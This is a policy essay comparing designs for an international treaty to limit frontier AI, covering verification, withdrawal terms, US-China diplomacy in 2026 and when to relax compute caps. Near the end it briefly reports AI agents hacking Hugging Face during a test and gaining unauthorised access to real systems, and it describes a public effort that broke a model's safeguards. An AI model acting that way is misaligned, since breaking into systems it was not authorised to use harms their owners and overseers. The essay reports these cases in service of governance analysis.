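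A larger difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining, but its restraint still makes the treaty look effective. Of 13 statistical studies of the treaty, six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

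In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made one of the more careful attempts to solve this problem by comparing members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for a non-member. Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matched countries may have differed in ways nobody could measure. According to CSIS, though, those differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

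The PNAS finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The finding is still a reason to doubt that promises alone would be enough.

Nobody appears to have published a formal rebuttal of the review, but other work is less pessimistic. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can attract states that would have behaved well anyway and still restrain them further. Gahagan's *Breaking Barriers*, which cites the review, uses matched comparisons before and after ratification to study the UN convention on discrimination against women. Ratification modestly reduced the legal barriers to women's employment and shrank the informal economy by nearly half a percentage point of GDP. Gahagan argues that earlier studies missed such effects because they used broad ratings that mixed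 law with practice.

Many arms control treaties provide no evidence on whether inspection works. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Strict inspection may not deter states from joining. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, reports that tougher inspection has not reduced the membership of arms control treaties. It warns that AI could be different, because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with laxer rules. That danger would be smaller if the treaty covered every country with many advanced chips.

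None of this evidence compares the four designs directly, so the cases below give each design some of the better features proposed for it. Under the minimal design, governments rely on their own intelligence services but have agreed on joint sanctions in advance. The agency can inspect a site unless a large majority of its council objects, and suspected work stops during the inspection. Under pooled control, only an international laboratory may build frontier AI, and several members can switch it off. The world government is democratic and includes every country.

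### A suspected secret project

Suppose an intelligence agency believes another party is hiding 10,000 H100s in a warehouse. Those chips could match the largest known training runs in just under four months.

Under the minimal design, the accuser can use the hotline within hours, but the other government can deny everything, as Moscow did for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar. A mistaken complaint does little harm. But if the accuser loses patience and sabotages a harmless data centre, it could start a war.

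An agency could have inspectors at the warehouse within a day or two. Inspection has a good record in one respect. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea left the treaty before producing its weapons. The agency's main weakness is that somebody has to request the inspection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, observes that states have not used formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power.

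They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. The agency would watch for it in electricity data, chip exports and cloud services. Automatic triggers would produce more false alarms, but these would be affordable. At the rental price used earlier, stopping 10,000 chips for 20 days would cost about $14 million.

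Pooled control doesn't make a hidden warehouse easier to find, although a large cluster outside the shared sites would be more obviously illegal. The laboratory's members could also cut the suspect off from their AI services. This threat would be weaker if the suspect hosted one of the shared sites and could retaliate by seizing it.

A world government could send police with a warrant, and no national government could lawfully refuse them entry. Local officials might still hide the project, as officials in Hebei and Shandong hid emissions from Beijing. A mistaken raid would do little harm if the owner could get compensation in court.

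### A dangerous method below the cap

Suppose instead that a researcher discovers how to train a dangerous model with only 10²² FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could do this in about a week, whereas it would need two years to reach MIRI's cap. To make the new method take two years as well, governments would have to monitor anything more powerful than about one-sixth of an H100. On the assumption used earlier, that is less computing power than two good gaming computers have.

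Lowering the cap would therefore do little unless governments also kept the method from spreading. Under the minimal design, the discoverer's government decides what to do. If it warns its rivals, it may reveal the method, and if it says nothing, it may gain a secret lead. It has no deadline for deciding, and the other governments may never learn of the discovery.

An agency could act on the day it received a report. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general could use the thirty-day emergency power to lower the threshold, and the technical body could pause a whole class of training runs. If the method proved harmless, researchers would have lost about a month of useful work.

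The agency would need staff who could recognise dangerous uses of AI. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon. They estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Hiring 100 specialists at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is small for a treaty of this importance. The specialists would also have to revise the rules constantly, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

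Pooled control has an advantage here if most frontier researchers work at the shared laboratory, because the discovery would probably happen there. The director could restrict access the same day. However, the laboratory exists to improve AI, so the director might prefer to use the method. Spies could also still steal it, as Klaus Fuchs stole secrets from the Manhattan Project.

Once the method is public, only a world government would have the authority to search private computers everywhere. Surveillance on that scale would take years to build, giving people who wanted to evade it time to prepare. If the method then proved harmless, everyone would have lost their privacy without becoming any safer.

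### A powerful outsider that races openly

In the third case, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty announces that it is building superintelligence. Nobody doubts that the project exists, so a false alarm would mean that the project was less dangerous than the treaty's members feared.

The time available to respond depends mostly on how many chips the state already has. Scher and colleagues think that if existing chips and the supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could match the largest known training runs within two weeks, far too soon for sanctions like those on Iran to work.

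Under the minimal design, the state's rivals could stop selling it chips within weeks, but other countries might keep trading with it. An agency's council could require every member to join the embargo. This would stop some of that trade, but it wouldn't affect the chips the state already had or could make itself. If the danger proved exaggerated, the members would have damaged their own economies as well as the outsider's.

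Disapproval would probably achieve even less. Wan and colleagues note that 111 states signed the 2008 convention against cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Russia and Ukraine have both used these weapons openly. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention still damages the reputation of states that use them. But reputational damage is unlikely to deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it military dominance.

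Members of a shared laboratory would have more to bargain with. They could offer the outsider a place in the project or threaten to build faster than it can. The offer might persuade a state that is racing because it fears being left behind, but the threat would give it another reason to race. If the outsider's project was harmless, the members might start a dangerous race.

A world government that includes every country has no outsiders, so it passes this case by definition. But a region with its own army and data centres might break away, and stopping it could mean a civil war, possibly with nuclear weapons on both sides.

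None of the designs that governments could set up soon handles this case well, at least if the country outside the treaty is the United States or China. Getting both countries to join matters more than which of the four institutions governments choose.

### A captured institution

International inspections have already been misused. In the 1990s American intelligence officers used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as American officials acknowledged in 1999. UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iraq didn't let them return until November 2002. Any government with something to hide could falsely accuse inspectors of spying to get rid of them.

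Anyone who took control of the minimal institution would gain little. A government that suspects abuse can stop sharing information the same day, and if the suspicion was wrong, it loses only a hotline and some trust.

An agency could do more damage, for example by harassing one country with inspections or passing its companies' secrets to a rival. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either can end a biased order against it. Removing a biased director-general is harder because both council members must agree, so one loyal to either power could finish a four-year term despite the other's objections. A drafter could let an independent panel suspend the director-general while it investigates. Smaller countries have no veto, and they would need a year to leave the treaty if the United States and China abused the agency together.

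If someone captured a shared laboratory, the other members would have to use their switches within hours, before the captor disconnected them. Acting on a false alarm would cut off AI services for users everywhere until the members restored them, but that would be much better than acting too late.

If someone captured a world government, citizens could turn to courts and elections, but the captor would have an army and could abolish both. If citizens rebelled because they wrongly suspected a capture, they might destroy a lawful government that had been protecting them.

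### The results side by side

In the table, E marks an entry supported by past cases. It means only that something similar has happened before, usually without AI. D marks an entry that follows the text of MIRI's draft. All other entries are judgements.

| Case | Design | Who acts first | Time to act | What could stop it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret project | Minimal | A rival's intelligence agency | Hours to complain, years to settle (E) | Denial (E) | Little, unless sabotage leads to war |
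| | Agency | A party, or an automatic trigger | A day or two to enter (D) | No request, or refused entry (E) | About $14 million |
| | Pooled control | Inspectors | A day or two to enter | Suspect seizes a shared site | A halt and lost AI services |
| | World government | Police | Hours or days | Local officials hide it (E) | One mistaken raid |
| Method below the cap | Minimal | Discoverer's government | No deadline | It keeps the secret | Little |
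| | Agency | Director-general | Same day (D) | Veto after 30 days (D), or the method spreads | A month of useful research |
| | Pooled control | Laboratory director | Same day | Spies (E), or a director who wants to use it | Some useful research |
| | World government | Security agencies | Years to build surveillance | Evasion | Everyone's privacy |
| Open race by outsider | Minimal | Rival governments | Weeks for an embargo, years for sanctions to work (E) | Other suppliers, or the outsider's own chips | Lost trade |
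| | Agency | Council | The same, but with every member | The outsider's own chips | More lost trade |
| | Pooled control | Laboratory's members | Weeks to make an offer, months to outpace it | The outsider's fear of the laboratory | An unnecessary race |
| | World government | Police or army | Immediate, if it controls the region | Secession | Civil war |
| Captured institution | Minimal | Any party | Same day | Almost nothing | A hotline and some trust |
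| | Agency | A council member | Days to veto an order, up to four years to replace the head (D) | The two powers collude | Inspectors are shut out |
| | Pooled control | Members with switches | Hours | Captor disables the switches | An interruption in AI services |
| | World government | Courts, voters or rebels | Years, or never | The captor's army | Loss of a lawful government |

Nearly everything in the table about pooled control and world government is a matter of judgement, because nobody has tried either for AI. The evidence for the other two designs comes mostly from weapons that take longer to build than an AI model takes to train.

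### How the answer depends on the danger

If misaligned AI is the main danger, the agency design does best among those that could exist within a few years. It works far better than the minimal design against a secret project, and its mistakes do little harm. A shared laboratory might be better at containing a new method, but it might also build the misaligned system itself. People who think nobody can yet control such a system should want the shared sites to be used for housing chips and studying safety, but not for training stronger models.

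World government looks strong in the first and third cases, but part of that strength comes from assuming that it already rules everyone. It would also be the hardest institution to correct if its own scientists made the fatal mistake.

The answer is less clear if concentrated power is the main danger. A minimal treaty creates no powerful institution to capture, but it might let a company or government win the race and dominate everyone else. Suppose the chance of this is 20% under a minimal treaty and 5% under a strong agency. The agency is safer unless it adds more than about 15 percentage points of risk by abusing its own power. An agency with no army and no frontier models of its own would probably add much less. But if controllable superintelligence is decades away, the 20% should be far lower for now, and the minimal treaty becomes the better choice.

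Pooled control and world government do worst on this measure, since capturing either one would produce the concentration of power that people fear. But if governments can't stop superintelligence and someone is certain to build it, pooled control is safer because it requires several countries' agreement, whereas other projects might answer to a single president or chief executive.

### If little time remains

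The best institution is useless if it is set up too late to prevent a catastrophe. A world government might take two centuries to set up, and even the European Coal and Steel Community took two years.

Two rival governments can begin inspecting each other sooner. American and Soviet inspectors started work in July 1988, seven months after the two countries signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although negotiations had taken years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-country treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. If the danger were a year away, a minimal treaty with this kind of mutual inspection would be the strongest design with a realistic chance of being ready. With five years, governments might be able to set up an agency.

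Better algorithms also shorten the time available for a response. The 10,000 hidden chips in the first case needed almost four months to match today's largest training runs. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, the same chips would need about twelve days next year and 28 hours the year after. Inspectors admitted at the 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft would then have about four hours before the 28-hour run finished, even if the council had ordered the inspection the moment training began.

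## Moving from today's agreements to a treaty

Governments have not yet set up even the minimal design. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks, open a channel for emergencies and share some testing, but they had no common risk limit, inspections or penalties.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China took the most concrete step at a summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If thieves copied an American model and began running it in Shanghai, American officials could warn Beijing, but nothing made public so far would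 oblige them to.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails, but reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump had already described discussing "standard guardrails" with Xi in May, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

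The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific about one promise from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Even if both governments keep the promise, it won't stop a laboratory from training a more capable model.

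At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls. But his government agreed to the incident channel with China that same week. He may therefore be open to a deal between two governments if it isn't presented as global governance.

Other governments want more. On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The group included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an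 institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would fall between a minimal design and an agency, because convening states doesn't bind them to act.

On 9 November, the governments of France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The first signatories did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

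China is building its own institution. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. The United States had already brought together 34 other countries in support of a statement favouring AI growth. If each power keeps building its own group, countries may have to choose between the groups before anybody negotiates a common limit.

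| Step in 2026 | Who agreed | What they agreed | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and dialogue | United States and China | To talk about risks and incidents | Hotline |
| "Minimum guardrails" | United States and China, by Trump's account | Undefined | Shared guardrails, so far without content |
| Call for Control | 22 leaders | To ask UN members to explore an institution | No new body yet |
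| Paris declaration | Six governments and ten companies | Common evaluation methods | Network of institutes, without power to pause a project |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | To establish the organisation | Policy coordination and shared benefits |

The UN also convened all 193 member states in Geneva in July for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will meet again in May 2027. In written consultations beforehand, governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Manheim blames the weakness of the pandemic treaty on this kind of disagreement about purpose.

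### Two routes to a treaty

States could start with a framework convention, which many could join before agreeing on detailed duties. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, recommends this for the organisation China has proposed. Huang favours it because states took years to conclude the IAEA's founding statute, and the agency's members often deadlock over their differing interests. Bodies for testing frontier models and sharing compute would each have their own protocol and voting rules, so a dispute over one need not delay the other.

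The countries behind the September Call could begin work on the convention without waiting for the United States or China, and poorer states would have a say from the start. However, Huang would leave military AI to separate treaties, so a government could keep a forbidden training run outside the convention by describing it as a defence project.

The larger drawback is that binding limits can take years to arrive. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, and the first binding limits under its Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989. That was fast for diplomacy, but if the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year, it would fall about 60-fold over the same period. The climate convention took much longer to produce binding limits. States adopted it in 1992, and its first binding emission targets came into force in 2005.

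Scher and colleagues prefer to start with the United States and China and let others join. They expect the two powers to attract nearly every other country, and with fewer decision-makers, the rules could change faster. The distribution of chips supports their choice. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. A treaty between the two could therefore cover about 90% of that computing power, while the 20 countries behind the Call share at most the remaining 10% or so.

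Nuclear diplomacy offers a precedent for this route too. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and agreed in less than two weeks on a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It took effect that October, and more than 100 other states eventually joined. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, because the treaty would have been worth little without their signatures.

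A deal between only the United States and China, the two AI powers, would need fewer signatures, which would give most other countries less bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are exceptions because their companies supply the chip industry. The deal would also depend on US-China relations, which a crisis over Taiwan or trade could ruin. Neither government has yet offered to limit its own training runs.

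Still, the short agreement is the better place for the risk limit and inspections, because no wider convention could enforce either without the United States and China. Meanwhile, the other governments can work on common tests, incident reports and access to useful AI. They should publish this work in a form that the two countries could adopt later, but the two countries shouldn't wait for it to be finished.

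### MIRI's staged plan

Scher and colleagues propose that governments adopt their agreement in stages, beginning with less demanding measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible, then adding more demanding ones as leaders become more worried. They note that arms control has usually developed this way. MIRI's May 2026 summary lists the first steps, and the agreement implies the order of most of the rest, since inspectors can't check how anyone uses a chip until they know where it is.

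| Step | What governments would do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises about use | Renounce AI attacks on critical infrastructure and similar acts | Only an unpublished understanding about military decisions |
| Contact | Set up secure channels between senior officials | Agreed in September |
| Notice | Announce major training runs in advance | Not agreed |
| Location | Find existing chips and track new ones | No joint effort |
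| Monitoring | Give inspectors continuing physical access to large sites | Not agreed |
| Limits | Cap training and restrict research | Not agreed |
| Automation | Replace some inspections with checks built into chips | Technology not ready |

The hardest step in the plan is moving from announcing training runs to disclosing where chips are located. Announcing a training run reveals one project, which a rival may already know about, while listing chips and their locations reveals roughly how much AI a government could build and which sites an enemy should bomb. The Soviet Union had the same objection to disclosing its uranium under the Baruch Plan. The two powers could reduce the danger by exchanging their lists in parts, perhaps a tenth at a time, so that neither exposed much before the other reciprocated.

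Staging also conflicts with Scher and colleagues' argument against waiting to impose a halt, which is partly that chips will spread and governments may build secret sites in the meantime. A plan that moves forward only when leaders feel ready leaves time for both. Fixed dates would help. For example, the parties could agree that advance notice begins in three months and chip counting in nine, unless both vote for a delay.

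### Bringing a treaty into force

A signed treaty doesn't fully bind anyone until it enters into force, and a badly chosen rule for when that happens can delay it indefinitely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 other states, and it entered into force less than two years after it was signed.

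To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together consumed two-thirds of the chemicals it covered. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold for compute, but two-thirds would be too low to guarantee that both the United States and China had joined. On the UN panel's figures, the United States alone has more than two-thirds of the compute, and all countries except China together have 85%, so the threshold would have to be above 85%. It would be simpler to require ratification by only the United States and China, so that no third country could hold up the treaty.

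In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves important treaties, and it is unlikely to reject one that the Party leadership wants. Approval in the United States is much less certain. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block a treaty even if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19, but in 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which received only 48 votes.

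The United States can also join an international agreement without a two-thirds vote:

| Method | Approval needed | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Any part of an AI agreement |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses, though opponents can usually force a 60-vote test in the Senate | Caps, inspections and domestic penalties |
| Executive agreement | The president alone, within existing powers | Hotlines, notices and exchanges of information |

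The United States has used the second method for arms control before. A 1961 law bars the government from accepting limits on American armed forces or weapons except through a treaty or an act of Congress. In 1972 Congress approved a five-year freeze on nuclear missile launchers by a joint resolution of both houses. An AI agreement could follow that example, although some senators would object that the president was avoiding the Senate's vote on treaties.

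A president acting alone couldn't carry out most of the MIRI draft. Its research ban would need criminal penalties, which only Congress can create, and its inspectors would need money that Congress controls. In practice, supporters therefore need either 67 senators or about 60 senators plus a majority of the House.

Senate approval doesn't make an agreement much more permanent. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but President George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002 without asking Congress. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote and has since left it twice. A law that requires companies to register chips and admit inspectors would be more durable than either form of agreement, because a president can't repeal it.

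Governments can also apply parts of a treaty before ratifying it. They provisionally applied the 1947 trade agreement that preceded the WTO for almost half a century. The United States and China could start exchanging notices of training runs the day they signed, while Congress debated the rest of the treaty.

### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they do. North Korea showed how a government can abuse the notice period. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice with one day left. In January 2003 it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. An AI treaty should state that a government which suspends its notice must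 give the full notice again before it can leave.

MIRI's withdrawal terms are much stricter. They require a departing government to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This prevents a government from building a huge cluster under the treaty's protection and then lawfully leaving to train a superintelligence on it.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), a July workshop paper, recommends a notice period of only four months. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of such a facility so far took about four months. If the parties had to give twelve months' notice and did so when construction began, they could still be bound eight months after the data centre opened. Finke also estimates that the United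 States leads China by only about seven months, which shows how much ground a country can lose in a year.

The two proposals differ because they make different assumptions about outsiders. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to stop a dangerous outsider, by force if necessary, so its members have no need to leave quickly. Finke assumes the coalition might fail to stop one. If governments share Finke's doubt, having to give twelve months' notice and lose their chips could keep them from joining. But if members could leave quickly and keep all their chips, either great power could use a minor rival as an excuse to do so.

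A treaty could combine the two withdrawal rules by allowing a four-month exit only when inspectors or an independent panel confirm that an outsider is close to breaking the limit, and requiring MIRI's terms in every other case. This still depends on the departing state obeying the limit while it waits. A government with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training cap within a day, so a government willing to break the law has no practical need to give notice.

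A state might still be able to leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, it would normally need every party's consent, but it could also argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might count as such a change, but would still omit the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### When to relax the limits

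Most supporters of a halt want it to end when AI becomes safe to develop, but earlier treaties provide little guidance on how to decide this. Finke examined the terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None named an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their terms for ending mainly dealt with a state that wanted to leave early.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for developing superintelligence. Researchers would have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), and experts would agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would have strong controls against misuse and theft, and a cautious, globally monitored project would develop the system. Leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

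Finke judges such conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance: accuracy (whether they track the real danger), sovereignty (how much freedom they leave to states), verifiability (whether everyone can tell when the parties have met them) and precedent (whether they have worked before).

| Basis for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
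| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

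The grade for incidents seems too high. A year without incidents under a strict cap is little evidence about models above the cap, as Finke acknowledges. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an incident on purpose.

Progress in safety is the most accurate basis for relaxing the cap, but it is easy to misjudge. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to break an AI system's safeguards, and nobody got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had accepted the private test as proof of safety, the parties would have relaxed the cap too soon.

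Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The parties would impose a compute cap for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions for raising it. The parties would have to accept these conditions, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or end it. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention, under which governments studied the ozone problem before deciding what to do. Under Finke's proposal, however, limits would already apply during the study.

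The weakness is that the cap lapses if the parties can't agree on an extension. A government that wanted to race could block the extension by rejecting every proposed condition. Finke recognises that developers who expected this could spend the five years preparing. They could buy chips and design a huge training run to start the day the cap ends.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty handled its time limit better by requiring a majority of the parties to decide, after 25 years, whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Ending it was not an option. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. An AI treaty could similarly offer a choice between raising the cap and keeping it for two more years. Some limits might then outlast the danger, but a government that believed this had happened could still use the withdrawal clause.

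### Designing institutions before a crisis

All this drafting may be wasted if governments don't yet want a treaty. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that it is nearly impossible to create meaningful international institutions before AI has caused a political shock. The United States can regulate its own companies without help and wants little from other countries on AI. Both it and China would have to expose valuable secrets to inspectors. Smaller countries have little leverage, and the two powers may see their proposals as attempts to catch up. In that case, the two powers would try to defeat early proposals, which would then do harm as well as waste effort.

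Leicht's best argument is that governments keep changing their minds about what AI is, so a compromise on consumer protection may be worthless once presidents see AI as a national security issue. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed when AI became politically important, partly because senior leaders didn't trust bargains that officials had made with other priorities in mind. Leicht expects successful agreements to be narrow reactions to events, like the 1922 naval treaty, which came when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the United States had little need for more ships.

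The events of 2026 partly support this. Aguirre recounts that AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test that summer, and the leaders who signed the September Call cited AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The United States and China then reached an agreement as narrow as Leicht would have predicted. But the incident did not lead to a limit on training, so a shock may be necessary but not enough to produce one.

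Leicht still wants policy researchers to draft proposals, but short, modular ones kept "in the drawer" that exhausted leaders could adopt at a crisis meeting without accepting a whole system. He also warns that hurried diplomacy can go badly wrong, as it did at Versailles in 1919. Scher and colleagues likewise want measures ready for when leaders decide to act, so they and Leicht now disagree mainly about whether to prepare one complete treaty or many separable parts.

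Past nuclear agreements support preparing the parts of a treaty before a crisis. The 1963 test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis by nine months, and its negotiators could work from a draft that Britain and the United States had presented two months before the crisis. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments built on guidelines from the previous year and adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. The convention needed just three states to enter into force, and did so that October.

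However, governments had time to negotiate after both of those crises. Leicht's approach works for misuse, cyberattacks or an expensive arms race, where the first disaster is survivable. It doesn't work if the first clear proof of danger is a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Waiting for a shock is therefore reasonable only if a survivable one comes first, which nobody can count on.

The incident channel is an obvious place for a modular draft. A single page could define an incident as the theft of a frontier model's weights, an AI agent breaking into outside systems, or the discovery of an undeclared training run above an agreed size. It could also require a first notice within 24 hours. Both governments could agree to this without believing in superintelligence, and it would fill the gap Berkowitz identifies.

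### Whether a weak start grows stronger

The ozone treaties are the best evidence that a weak agreement can lead to a strong one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months after its adoption, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required richer countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

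The parties could move so quickly partly because the protocol made its limits easy to tighten. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most richer and most developing countries can strengthen the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds all parties without new ratification. Regular scientific reviews gave the parties reasons to act, and trade limits kept non-parties from profiting.

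The nuclear record is more mixed. The IAEA became stronger mainly after its failures. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency's board approved a protocol that gave inspectors wider access, but the protocol is still voluntary, and several countries with nuclear facilities have refused it. American-Russian limits on strategic weapons have weakened. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and Finke notes that the treaty has since expired.

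The partial test ban of 1963 may have delayed a full one. It ended most radioactive fallout, and much of the public pressure to stop testing faded as a result. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, and most of the roughly 2,000 tests in history took place after the treaty. Governments didn't finish negotiating a full ban until 1996. On the other hand, a partial ban may have been the only kind possible in 1963. Talks on a full ban had stalled early that year because the United States wanted about seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

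AI guardrails could have the same effect as the partial ban. If they prevented visible harm, such as attacks on companies and hospitals, voters might lose interest while laboratories continued towards superintelligence. Guardrails could still save lives and give officials practice in working together, so a better response than rejecting them is to write the next steps into the first agreement, including a date for negotiating a risk limit and a way to tighten that limit without returning to the Senate.

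Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a definition of an incident, advance notice of the largest training runs, and a six-month deadline for their officials to propose a limit. None of this would require inspectors or a vote in Congress. If the deadline passed without a proposal, other governments would at least know that the hotline was not leading to a treaty.
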